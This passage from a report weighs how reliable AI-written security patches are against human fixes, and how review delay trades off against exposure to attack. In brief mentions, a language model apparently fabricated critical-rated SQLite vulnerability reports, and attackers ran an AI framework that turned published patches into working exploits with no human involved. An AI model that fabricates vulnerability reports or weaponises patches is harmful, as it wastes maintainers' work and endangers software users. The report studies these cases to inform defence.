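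Some alerts and vulnerability reports describe bugs that do not exist. According to AppSec Santa, the security company JFrog analyzed six reports about the database SQLite and believes a language model wrote them. Official vulnerability databases rated them critical. One report described a patch to a file that had not changed between the two versions concerned. A repair agent working from such a report would change code that was never faulty, and the change would count as a fix if a developer merged it.

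### Who answers for a bad patch

Zorz asked Oliveira who would be responsible if an AI patch fixed one weakness but introduced another: the developer who merged it, the security team that turned on the feature, or GitHub. Oliveira answered that GitHub is accountable for the quality of its suggestions, while customers decide what to merge, as they do with any other change. Customers are the first to be harmed by a bad patch, but he did not say what GitHub would owe them.

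This arrangement assumes that the customer can judge the patch. Zorz raised the case of an agent that opens 2,000 pull requests overnight. Oliveira replied that GitHub groups the fixes into campaigns and lets the customer set the pace. He advised security chiefs to remove false and duplicate alerts, then start with vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, that are reachable in the running application, or that affect important systems. Each fix should come with evidence that it removes the weakness and preserves expected behaviour. He would expand use of the tool only if it reduces serious risk without causing unacceptable regressions.

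Even so, reviewing a patch properly may take as much knowledge as writing it. Wheeler quotes 1Password's researchers, who argue that anyone who understands a complex vulnerability well enough to approve a patch could usually have written a good one. They had chosen unusually difficult vulnerabilities, and a simpler flaw, such as a missing bounds check, takes much less study. But if they are right about the difficult cases, a customer who approves hundreds of patches a day is accepting responsibility for changes nobody has understood.

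### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives Microsoft and other selected organisations early access to its Mythos model so they can find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have similar tools. According to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished in August 2026, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's collaboration software SharePoint in April alone. A manager told engineers in May that they were in "a mad dash" to catch up, because the model was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them.

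Anthropic described the same bottleneck in its May 2026 update on Glasswing. The update, as quoted by 1Password, says that progress in software security now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch vulnerabilities, and no longer on how quickly they can find them. These accounts explain why companies want automatic repair, but they don't include figures on how many AI-written patches the participants used or how many of those patches failed.

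### Patch the Planet

Patch the Planet, part of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme Project Daybreak, began in June 2026 as a joint effort with the security company Trail of Bits to help open-source projects. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each project and uses OpenAI's models to look for bugs. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that the models also report many bugs that are not real, so engineers check every security issue by hand before they send it to the maintainers. The engineers then write patches with the coding agent Codex and submit them to the maintainers, who decide which ones to use. According to Hussain, the companies Calif and HackerOne helped to sort and disclose the findings.

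In the first week the engineers opened 64 pull requests, and maintainers merged 37 of them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says the merged changes included new tests, fuzzing tools, security scanning and features the maintainers had been meaning to add. A public list from Trail of Bits (2026) also includes eight merged fixes that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote themselves after Trail of Bits privately reported the bugs. The number of merged changes is therefore not a count of AI-written security patches.

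Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* keeps a running total for the whole programme. In early November 2026 it covered 72 codebases.

| Status of the issue | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, no patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch waiting for the maintainers | 207 | 10% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |
| Total | 2,055 | 100% |

Maintainers had merged 472 of the 679 patches, or 70%, and the rest were still waiting. The total has no category for rejected patches, so 70% is not an acceptance rate. Either maintainers had rejected none, or Trail of Bits had moved the rejected ones to another category or left them out. Two-thirds of the issues had no patch, even though a frontier model and paid engineers were available.

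Trail of Bits also publishes comments from maintainers, one of whom wrote that the findings were all correct and that the patches worked after minor changes. The company chose the comments, so they are not a fair sample. They do show that maintainers sometimes corrected a patch before merging it, so some merged patches are partly human work.

### Two disputed patches

Mierczuk and colleagues at 1Password included a case study of two Patch the Planet patches in the paper on their experiment. They present the patches as an example of the limits of AI patching, and argue that their testing tool would have helped defenders see those limits.

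flyingpenguin, the paper's fiercest critic, draws attention to what the maintainers did. The maintainers of freenginx, a version of the web server nginx, turned down a patch from Trail of Bits and shipped their own fix. According to flyingpenguin, their fix contained a bug that let anyone connecting to the server crash it. flyingpenguin combines this with the faulty first fix for the Linux vulnerability in 1Password's experiment, and concludes that the only human success rate in the paper is zero out of two. Two cases are far too few for a rate. But the freenginx case does show that a maintainer's decision is an imperfect test of a patch. In a record of acceptance, the AI patch would count as a failure and the fix that could crash the server as a success.

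The objections from Trail of Bits that Wheeler summarises concern the experiment, not these two patches.

### What Trail of Bits found in its merged patches

In October 2026, Trail of Bits published better evidence from a review of its own merged work in the post *Your AI agent fixed the bug, but what else did it change?* An AI agent looked for possible regressions in each patch and tried to demonstrate them by running the same input before and after the change. An engineer then checked the results. Trail of Bits confirmed 21 regressions in more than 130 merged pull requests. Sixteen changed how the software worked, four broke the build or the tests, one made the software slower, and none removed a security protection.

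That is about 16 regressions for every 100 pull requests. The share of pull requests with a regression could be lower, since one pull request can contain several. In all 21 cases, both the engineer who submitted the patch and the maintainers who merged it missed the regression.

The true number of regressions is probably higher, because the agent's results varied from run to run. The 21 regressions came from 58 candidates in a single run, and each further run produced new candidates for engineers to sort through. The rate among actual fixes could also be higher if some of the pull requests only added tests or tools, as in the first week.

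The review did not measure how often a patch failed to fix the vulnerability. Trail of Bits' definition of a regression excludes incomplete fixes. "None broke a security protection" therefore means that the patches did not make the software less safe, but some may still have left the original vulnerability partly open. The company is building an evaluation to test whether its patches also stop variants of the reported bug.

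The review led Trail of Bits to write two sets of instructions for coding agents. The first, for writing patches, requires a test that fails on the old code, passes on the patched code and fails again once the patch is removed. The last step makes it less likely that the test passed because of an unrelated change in the test setup. The agent must also work out which security rule the bug violated and fix that violation, instead of blocking one input.

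The second set of instructions is for finding regressions. The agent must reproduce each suspected regression on a running copy of the software, and another agent that can't see the first one's reasoning must repeat the result. On the 21 known regressions, this produced 25% fewer false alarms than just asking Codex to review the pull request. But the agent didn't gather enough evidence to confirm some of the real regressions, so a team that relied on it to approve patches would let those through.

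### Security pull requests from agents

Developers also use general coding agents to fix vulnerabilities outside any organised programme. Wang, Do and Jermier (2025), in *Automated vs. Human Security Patching Patterns in Pull Requests*, searched a collection of 932,791 agent pull requests on GitHub and 6,618 human ones. They filtered the pull requests by keyword, then had a language model decide which were about security. It labelled 10,001 of the agents' pull requests (1.2%) and 169 of the human ones (3.3%) as security-related. Among the agents, Claude Code had the highest share (2.3%) and Codex the lowest (1.0%).

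The agents' descriptions of their security changes averaged 182 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1,217 for the human ones, although the agents' code changes were only about a quarter shorter. A reviewer therefore has less information for judging whether an agent understood the vulnerability.

The study cannot provide an acceptance rate, because the researchers meant to include only merged pull requests. It also did not follow the changes after merging. Its filter for unmerged pull requests removed only about 9% of the agents' pull requests, which would mean that maintainers had merged more than 90%. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* found a merge rate of 71.5% in another sample, so either the two samples differ greatly or the filter missed some unmerged pull requests.

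Wang, Do and Jermier also cite earlier research in which maintainers merged many of the agents' security fixes within a day but left a large share of the others open for a long time. Quick approval may mean that a fix was simple and clearly right, or that nobody looked at it closely.

### Fixes that later fail

To judge how reliable deployed AI patches are, we need to know what share of them developers later removed, replaced or fixed again. In August 2026, AppSec Santa searched for this rate for AI security fixes and found none from any company or university. The accounts of deployed systems described here don't include one either. Trail of Bits' October review comes closest, but it counts regressions, whether or not anyone later repaired them. *Who Finishes the Job?* counted later fixes to merged agent changes, but it covered changes of every kind.

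Even a published revert rate would give only a minimum for the share of bad patches, since developers may never learn that a fix was incomplete. A low rate could mean that the patches were good or that nobody had tested them hard enough.

The choice of bugs can also make a system look better than it is. Engineers have written patches for only a third of the issues in Patch the Planet. Later patches will fail more often if the engineers began with the easy issues, but could fail less often if they began with the most serious ones, which may also be the hardest. A large number of patches can also cover a narrow range of problems. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) searched GitHub for one faulty piece of code that lets an attacker read files outside the permitted folder. It found the code in 1,756 projects, confirmed each case by carrying out the attack, and had GPT-4 write patches to send to the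 maintainers. Success on all 1,756 would show only that the model could fix this one kind of mistake very reliably.

The organisations also decide what to publish, and most of them sell the models or services involved. Trail of Bits is a partial exception because it published a count of its own mistakes, but it did so while introducing tools meant to prevent them.

### Is any system running without human approval?

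In every system described here whose approval process is public, a person approves each patch before it becomes part of the software. Facebook's engineers approved SapFix's patches, and Chrome's developers, GitHub's customers and the maintainers in Patch the Planet do the same now. The systems in the DARPA competition submitted patches without human help, but to a scoring system rather than to software in use.

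Companies have gone further in automating delivery. Chrome downloads updates in the background and installs them when the user restarts the browser, so users do not approve individual patches. Chrome also relies on more than 2,300 outside components, which Google is starting to move to a system that automatically brings in the newest version of each. Google plans to use safety information from other projects to guard against bad updates, but it does not say whether a developer will approve each one. Of these systems, this one is the closest to patching without review, although the patches come from the components' own maintainers, who may have reviewed them before release.

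## How often human security fixes are wrong, and what review catches

Human approval makes AI patches safer only if reviewers reject the wrong ones. An organisation that refuses AI patches still depends on patches written by people, some of which are also wrong.

### Bad fixes for ordinary bugs

Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010), in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, read the comments on bugs that developers had closed and later reopened in three Java projects. They attributed 66% to 80% of the reopenings to bad fixes. Developers had reopened 4% to 7% of all bugs in these projects, so bad fixes affected roughly 3% to 5%.

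Their best-known figure, 9%, covers the Apache foundation's whole bug database. It is the sum of 1,977 bad fixes and 830 duplicate reports, divided by 31,201 bugs. Without the duplicates, it is 6%. Both figures are shares of all reported bugs, including any that nobody fixed, so the share of fixes that were bad is probably higher.

One bug in Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, took three attempts in three months to fix. The first fix skipped a case that the programmer admitted in a comment they had "no idea" how to handle. The second covered that case but broke other behaviour, and the third worked.

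*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes instead of bug reports. The fixes were for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of them were wrong and had affected users. For concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, the figure was 39%.

### Security fixes that needed another fix

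Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, cite an estimate that 12% of security fixes are incomplete or faulty. The estimate comes from 3,094 vulnerabilities published between 2005 and 2016 in open-source projects. Researchers searched the projects' histories for later changes that mentioned the same vulnerability or its first patch, and found such changes for 22% of them. They excluded cases where developers had made all the changes within a day, which left 440, and read a random sample of 50.

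In 26 of the 50 cases the first patch was incomplete, and in 17 it introduced a new error. These counts imply that about 7% of fixes in the whole collection were incomplete and 5% introduced an error. Four of the 50 cases had both problems, so about 11% of fixes in the collection had at least one. Developers typically took six months to correct an incomplete fix but one month to correct one that introduced an error, probably because users notice when something stops working.

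*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) covered many more vulnerabilities and found a much lower rate. Of 25,113 vulnerabilities with public patches, 641 (2.6%) had an incomplete first fix and 119 (0.5%) had a fix that introduced a bug. But the study counted only patches listed in the National Vulnerability Database, whose staff seldom update an entry after publishing it. In the earlier collection, the database listed several patches for 11.5% of vulnerabilities, about half the 22% researchers found when they also searched the projects' histories.

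The database is especially likely to miss late corrections. Among the incomplete fixes whose patches Qi, Li and Wang could date, developers completed 65% within a day. In those cases, many users would never have installed the incomplete version.

Two of their examples from the Linux kernel show how small the mistakes can be. In the file system XFS, an attacker could supply a count large enough to cause an overflow. The first patch rejected counts above a maximum, but the program stored the count as a signed number, so it could read a very large value as negative and accept it. The developers corrected this 18 days later. Another patch added a check on network device names. The function it called returned zero or a positive number for a valid name, but the developer treated only zero as valid, so the patched kernel rejected most valid names.

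Liu and colleagues collected 26 incomplete or faulty kernel fixes by searching 17 databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect". Because they searched only for faulty fixes, their collection can't be used to estimate how often fixes are wrong, but it shows that people make the same mistakes as AI agents. Some developers mistook the crash's symptom for its cause. Others fixed the fault in one place and overlooked similar code elsewhere. One patch corrected several file systems but missed tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. Most of the mistakes went unnoticed for 50 to 200 days, and one typing error for more than four years.

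A more direct method is to run the original attack on the version that is supposed to be safe. In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) did this for JavaScript packages. Of 947 vulnerabilities with a patch on record, they could install the patched version for 906. The original exploit still worked in 94 of these (10%). In some of the 94 cases, the record may list the wrong version. But for two packages, the exploit also worked on the newest release, which every public advisory listed as safe. One had more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other more than 500,000.

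### Attackers returning to patched vulnerabilities

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix is available. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), by Google's security research team Project Zero, reports that a quarter of the zero-days attackers were caught using in 2020 were closely related to vulnerabilities already made public. Dark Reading (2021) puts the count at 6 of 24 and adds that three more attacks exploited poorly patched flaws.

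The share was higher in 2022. Stone (2022), a member of the team, found that at least 9 of the 18 zero-days detected by mid-June were variants of vulnerabilities that developers had already patched. Four were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2021. For the full year, Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* reports 17 such variants among 41 zero-days.

Stone describes several of the failed patches. In Windows and Chrome, developers blocked the path that the proof of concept used but left the underlying fault in place, so attackers reached it by another path. An iOS patch checked that a size was below a maximum but did not check for a minimum. In WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, a change undid a fix from 2013.

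These figures are shares of known attacks, so they don't measure what share of patches were wrong. Developers may have released thousands of sound patches in the same years. The counts also miss undetected attacks, and Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022) acknowledges that nobody knows how many there are. But the figures do show that attackers exploit incomplete fixes.

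Afonso and colleagues counted how many newly published vulnerabilities, not attacks, were of the same type as one that developers had already patched in the same package. These recurrences made up at most 10% of each year's vulnerabilities through 2024, 14% in 2025 and 45% in the first seven months of 2026. The AI agent OpenClaw alone accounted for about 40% of the 2026 recurrences. Without OpenClaw, recurrences made up 34% of the 2026 vulnerabilities.

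The increase does not mean that patches suddenly got worse. A recurrence may involve different code from the earlier vulnerability, and Afonso and colleagues counted it only if the earlier patch had stopped the earlier exploit. In established libraries, the recurrence was typically reported 2.8 years after the earlier vulnerability. AI tools that search old code for bugs could explain many of these late discoveries, but there isn't enough data to confirm that.

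### Why the human and AI rates are not comparable

The 11% figure for human security fixes is not directly comparable with the 39% of Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed another PatchBench check, so the gap doesn't show that people are more than three times as reliable. The human figure includes only mistakes that someone later noticed and recorded. For the Codex figure, researchers tried to break each patch as soon as the agent had written it.

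Nobody knows how many human mistakes remain undiscovered. The gap in the plexus-utils archive fix, described earlier, stayed open for nine years. Liu and colleagues searched for similar code that earlier kernel patches had missed and found two incomplete fixes that nobody had reported. If people eventually notice only half of all wrong fixes, the true rate is 22% rather than 11%.

Released human patches have also been through whatever testing and review the project requires, while most AI patches in benchmarks have had no human review. We know much less about people's first drafts, because the students in the homework experiments were beginners.

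Most benchmarks also use the developers' patch as the standard, so human patches are correct by definition. Benchmark designers may also remove the cases where people failed. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues discarded tasks in which the official fix left the root cause in place. This makes PatchBench a better test of AI agents but prevents anyone from using it to compare them with human developers.

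On the other hand, PatchBench's vulnerabilities are unusually difficult, while the human rates cover both easy and difficult ones. This makes AI agents look worse by comparison.

A fair comparison would put human and AI patches through the same tests. The exploit test by Afonso and colleagues comes close, because PatchBench also checks first whether a patch stops the known exploit. Up to 10% of the human fixes failed to stop the exploit, compared with about 3% of Codex's patches. But Codex had the exploit and could keep revising its patch until the exploit stopped working. The programs and types of vulnerability also differed. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged, so human patches also do worse on a second review.

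### How well people review AI-written code

To measure what share of faults reviewers catch, researchers need patches whose faults they already know. Otherwise, they can't tell which faults the reviewers missed.

The two experts who read Claude Code's patches for the DARPA competition's vulnerabilities rejected many that had passed every automatic check. But the study used their verdicts to decide which patches were correct, so it couldn't measure what they missed. The Patch the Planet review counted regressions that reviewers had missed, but not the faults they had caught before merging.

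Unfamiliarity with the code seems to contribute to wrong fixes. Yin and colleagues found that the developers and reviewers of such fixes usually did not know enough about the code involved, and that 27% of the wrong fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files before. However, Qi, Li and Wang found that almost all the patches that introduced a new vulnerability came from founders, core developers or other very experienced contributors, though this may only mean that such people write most security patches.

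AI also gives reviewers more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company where AI came to write about 90% of pull requests. Compared with early 2025, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, which suggests that a smaller share received close attention. Developers merged about the same percentage of pull requests as before. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that a merge rate means little once review becomes lenient or automatic.

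*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience with agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. Over the same period, approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell. The researchers suspect people were approving agents' work out of habit as their workload grew. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks agents do well and given them more of those. The researchers point out that the agents' pull requests did not get smaller, but size is a weak measure of difficulty.

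Developers' accounts fit the first explanation. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that the number and size of AI-written changes, and uncertainty about their purpose, caused fatigue, which led to shallow or missed reviews. Of these developers, 62% agreed that review had become less of a chance to mentor colleagues, and 19% disagreed. If people learn less from reviews, future reviewers may know the code less well, which is the weakness that Yin and colleagues found behind many wrong fixes. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 25.9% of respondents called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem, and 34.8% a minor one.

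### What happens after AI code is merged

Studies of merged code show which errors review missed, but they disagree about whether AI or human code is worse. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that 4.5% of agents' merged changes needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. The odds ratio of 1.62 reported earlier implies a rate of about 2.8% for human changes in the same projects. Including later changes that looked like fixes but were not confirmed raises the agents' rate to 22.9%, so the real figure could be well above 4.5%. Thirty days is also too short to reveal most incomplete security fixes.

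*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the opposite. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "crash" in their descriptions, then traced each bug back to the change that caused it. Throughout the period they studied, a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of humans' contained a change that caused a bug. A larger pull request has more chances to contain a bug, so this result could reflect both the kind of work agents do and how well they do it.

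In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran a code scanner on 1,210 bug fixes that agents had written and maintainers had merged. Most of the new problems it reported were poor style or structure. Likely bugs were less common but often severe. These results suggest that merging is weak evidence of quality, although a scanner's warning does not prove that a fix is wrong.

### Unreviewed AI patches, reviewed AI patches and human patches

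An organisation deciding whether to wait for review needs to know the error rates of AI patches without review, AI patches after review, and human patches. The first is the only rate that researchers have measured by directly testing patches for both incomplete fixes and broken behaviour.

| Type of patch | Where the figure comes from | Found to be wrong | What the figure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
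| AI, automatic checks only | Best agents on the DARPA competition's vulnerabilities | About 20% | Faults that the expert reviewers overlooked |
| AI, stops the PoC | Codex on PatchBench, from Shen and colleagues | 39% | Faults that passed the added checks |
| AI, after human review | Merged work from Patch the Planet | About 16 regressions per 100 pull requests | Incomplete fixes |
| Human, as released | Open-source vulnerabilities published 2005–2016 | About 11% | Faults that nobody has found or recorded |

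The rate for human patches is based on vulnerabilities published before 2017. The rate for reviewed AI patches is based on only one programme and excludes the failures that matter most for security.

The share of approved AI patches that are wrong depends heavily on the reviewers. Suppose 20 of 100 AI patches that pass the automatic checks are wrong, and reviewers approve all 80 correct ones. If the reviewers catch half of the wrong patches, 10 of the 90 they approve are wrong, or 11%, the same as the minimum for human patches. If they are tired and catch only a quarter, 16% of the approved patches are wrong. If 40 of the 100 patches are wrong to begin with, catching half still leaves 25% of the approved patches wrong.

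## What delay costs and what a bad update costs: measurements

Exposure time is how long a vulnerability stays exploitable in running systems. Human review lengthens it, but skipping review makes a bad update more likely to reach users. To decide whether to review, an organisation needs to estimate how much harm a day of delay and a bad update would each cause.

### Writing, reviewing, releasing and installing a fix

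After someone finds a vulnerability, people have to write a fix, review it, release it and install it. Writing the fix is often quick. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that most SWE-bench tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Security fixes probably take longer, and the estimate doesn't include the wait before anyone starts.

That wait can be long. In Patch the Planet, two-thirds of the issues still had no patch after five months. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that only 126 of the 23,019 findings Anthropic announced from Project Glasswing had led to an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The gap exaggerates the backlog, because some findings may be false and developers can fix a bug without a catalogue entry.

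There are few figures for review. The experts who reviewed Claude Code's patches for the DARPA competition's vulnerabilities spent roughly 45 minutes on each. That underestimates the delay, since a patch may wait much longer for a reviewer than the reading takes. In Patch the Planet, about 30% of the patches were still waiting for the maintainers. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs of bug reports that forced programmes such as cURL's to close. Those were reports rather than finished patches, but in a small project the same few people usually handle both.

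How long a finished fix waits for release depends on the supplier's schedule. Microsoft releases most Windows fixes once a month, so a fix finished on a random day waits about two weeks on average. This average is calculated from the monthly schedule and is too high for emergency fixes, which Microsoft releases early. A company that runs its own web service can release a fix within minutes.

Installation is the best-measured stage. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes data that the security company Qualys supplied for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The data cover vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, as listed by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In 2025, 35% of affected installations were still unpatched 28 days after CISA listed the vulnerability, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% remained unpatched in the long run. Qualys's customers pay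 for help with tracking vulnerabilities, so they probably patch faster than most organisations. The figures also start from CISA's listing, which can come well after the patch, so the delay since the patch's release is often longer.

The typical time to install a fix depends on what one counts. Abbasi gives a median of 9 days from detecting a vulnerability to closing it. Verizon gives 43 days for fully resolving one, up from 32 the year before. The 9 days probably refer to single installations and the 43 days to fixing every affected machine in an organisation. The Center for Internet Security calls the 43-day figure a mean, while CPO Magazine calls it a median. CPO Magazine also reports that organisations patched only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list.

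Both figures may leave out cases that are still open. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* explains that an average over closed cases can improve when staff fix the easy ones and leave the hard ones open. It recommends measuring how long an organisation takes to fix half of its open vulnerabilities. In older data from more than 500 organisations, this took 159 days. That figure includes many vulnerabilities that nobody was exploiting, so it overstates how long urgent ones take.

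Abbasi argues that processes that depend on human triage and approval can't go much faster, and that companies need automatic remediation. In data from Qualys, which sells remediation tools, the workload grew 7.7-fold in four years while organisations closed more vulnerabilities than ever. These data don't establish that human triage and approval set such a limit. Skipping code review would also leave most of the installation delay, since companies would still have to test updates and schedule restarts.

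A day spent reviewing a fix usually carries less risk than a day's delay in installing it, because maintainers often review fixes while the vulnerability is still secret, and users install them after it has become public. While it is secret, only people who have found it themselves can exploit it. Review carries more risk if attackers already know about the vulnerability, or if an open-source project reviews the fix in public. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* found in older data that over 80% of exploited vulnerabilities had a patch by the time their catalogue entry appeared. In those cases, writing the patch faster could have shortened only the secret period.

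### How soon attackers strike

Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data on exploited vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026, it identified the first evidence of exploitation for 495 vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts time from the publication of the catalogue entry, a rough date of disclosure.

| First known exploitation | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
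| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

The median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The true times are probably shorter, because an attack may begin before anyone reports it. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted 884 such vulnerabilities for all of 2025, and attackers had exploited 29% of them on or before the day they were published.

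Google's figures look far more alarming. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a mean time to exploit of −7 days for 2025, so attacks began on average a week before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google's figures come partly from investigating break-ins, which favours vulnerabilities that skilled attackers use. A few long-running secret attacks can also make the mean negative. For example, if attackers exploit one vulnerability 200 days before its patch and nine others 10 days after theirs, the mean is −11 days.

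Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a median of 5 days between a vulnerability's publication and its listing by CISA. The figure covers only recent vulnerabilities with a severity of at least 7 out of 10. It leaves out those that attackers first exploit years later, so it understates the delay for exploited vulnerabilities in general. But CISA may list a vulnerability some time after the first attack, so the figure may also overstate the time from publication to attack.

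The most useful figures for deciding how quickly to install a patch cover vulnerabilities that attackers had not exploited before disclosure. The security company StackHawk (2026) cites a Google analysis in which attackers exploited 12% of these vulnerabilities within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. These must be shares of the vulnerabilities that attackers eventually exploited, since attackers exploit only a small fraction of all disclosed vulnerabilities. The percentages also overstate the long-run shares, because the data don't yet include vulnerabilities that attackers will first exploit years later.

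That missing future data also makes exploitation look faster in recent years than in earlier ones. jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, criticises a website that shows time to exploit falling from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days. The site defines time to exploit in two ways, one ending with an attack and the other with the release of exploit code. Few people tracked exploitation in 2018, and the catalogue often records the wrong disclosure date. The site counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while the competing database jericho works on had 89. jericho has an interest in defending that database, but the site's inconsistent definitions are still a serious fault.

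Exploitation has become more common, but it is less clear whether it has become faster. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google counted 18 newly exploited vulnerabilities a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. Most of the growth came from vulnerabilities that already had a patch. But VulnCheck's count of vulnerabilities exploited within 31 days of publication has stayed at about 200 per half-year since 2024. Google's data cover two more months, including a sharp rise in August.

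### How many vulnerabilities attackers ever exploit

Attackers are known to exploit very few of the vulnerabilities that researchers disclose. Garrity's ratio of newly exploited to newly published vulnerabilities was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, because publications grew faster than exploitation. Rapid7 reports 0.8% for severe vulnerabilities in 2025. Both figures underestimate the share that attackers will ever exploit, since they exclude undetected and future attacks.

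Garrity found about the same rate for vulnerabilities that AI had helped to find, with attackers having exploited 14 of 1,061 (1.3%). Mascellino reports that half of the vulnerabilities Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. The AI-discovered vulnerabilities may therefore be more dangerous, even if attackers have not yet exploited them more often.

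VulnCheck's numbers give a rough estimate of the average risk of waiting. If 495 is 1.4% of the vulnerabilities published in that half-year, there were about 35,000. Attackers first exploited 75 of them, about 0.2% of the total, between 1 and 31 days after publication. If those attacks were spread evenly over the month, a week's delay would carry a risk of about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. The risk in the first week is probably higher, because attackers tend to move early. But this is the chance of an attack anywhere in the world, and the chance of one on a particular organisation is much smaller.

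### Attacks made from patches

Releasing a patch shows attackers where the vulnerability is, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what was wrong with the part that changed. Kenna Security's *The Flaw of Averages in Averaging Flaws* found that the publication of exploit code rises sharply around the release of a patch. Suppliers usually announce the vulnerability at the same time, so the data don't show how much of the rise is due to the patch itself.

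In November 2026 Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers using an AI system to turn patches into attacks with no human involved. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, the system compares popular web applications before and after a patch, writes an exploit for the flaw it identifies, and runs it. Google found the system on a single exposed server, which also held data stolen from victims.

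The discovery shows that attackers have automated the whole process, but not how often it succeeds. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, adds that defenders face many model-written exploits that don't work. But Riley describes two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, for which security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. By the fourth day, attackers, who had probably used language models too, had begun a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. Other attackers had been exploiting the flaws before disclosure, so the patch was not attackers' only source of information.

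An incomplete public fix can therefore be worse than no fix. Suppose that only a few people know of a vulnerability, and that publishing a patch makes attempts to exploit it ten times as common. If the patch blocks 80% of those attempts, twice as many succeed as before. But if attackers are already using the vulnerability widely, publishing the patch gives them little new information, and blocking most of their attempts helps.

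Microsoft's SharePoint patches of July 2025 show that a partial fix can leave users exposed to a large campaign within weeks. Microsoft acknowledged that its first update had only partly addressed the vulnerabilities, and attackers exploited two variants of them. At least two groups did so before Microsoft released further patches later that month, according to Help Net Security, and three more did so afterwards. *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* (2026) lists both variants among the ten vulnerabilities that attackers targeted most often in 2025. The sequence does not prove that attackers learned of the variants from the first patch.

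A company that runs its own servers can avoid part of this problem by patching them without publishing the change. If the AI-written patch turns out to be incomplete, outsiders have learned nothing from it. Maintainers of open-source software cannot do this, because anyone can read their changes.

### How often updates break things

The available rates measure how often patches are faulty, not how often they cause failures at the organisations that install them. As earlier sections reported, about 5% of human security fixes introduced an error that developers later corrected, and Trail of Bits found about 16 regressions per 100 pull requests in Patch the Planet. Both figures are probably too low because they leave out errors that nobody has found.

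Many of these errors affect only users with a particular configuration, so one faulty patch is unlikely to disrupt most of the organisations that install it. But suppliers combine many fixes in one update. If each of 50 fixes independently has a 5% chance of introducing an error, the update has a 92% chance of containing at least one. Large updates therefore normally contain an error, which most users never notice.

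An ordinary example of a bad update is the Windows security update of 11 January 2022, which broke some of the VPN connections people use to reach their employer's network from home. Microsoft released a repair six days later. Until then, users could restore their connection by removing the update, but this also reopened the vulnerabilities it had fixed. In a hypothetical company where 200 employees each lost two hours of work worth $50 an hour, the cost would be $20,000. A loss of this kind is limited and ends once the company removes the update.

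### The CrowdStrike outage

The worst case on record did much more damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on Windows computers. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so when it crashed, Windows crashed too. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers went down and stressed that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, so if its estimate is biased, it is probably too low.

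People made the update, which contained new data for recognising attacks. It did not change Falcon's code, so it was not a patch, but like an overfitting patch it passed every check and was still wrong. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the data required Falcon to check 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon read memory beyond the end of the list. CrowdStrike's earlier tests had never triggered the fault because they accepted any value in the 21st position, and a bug in its automatic validator let the faulty data through.

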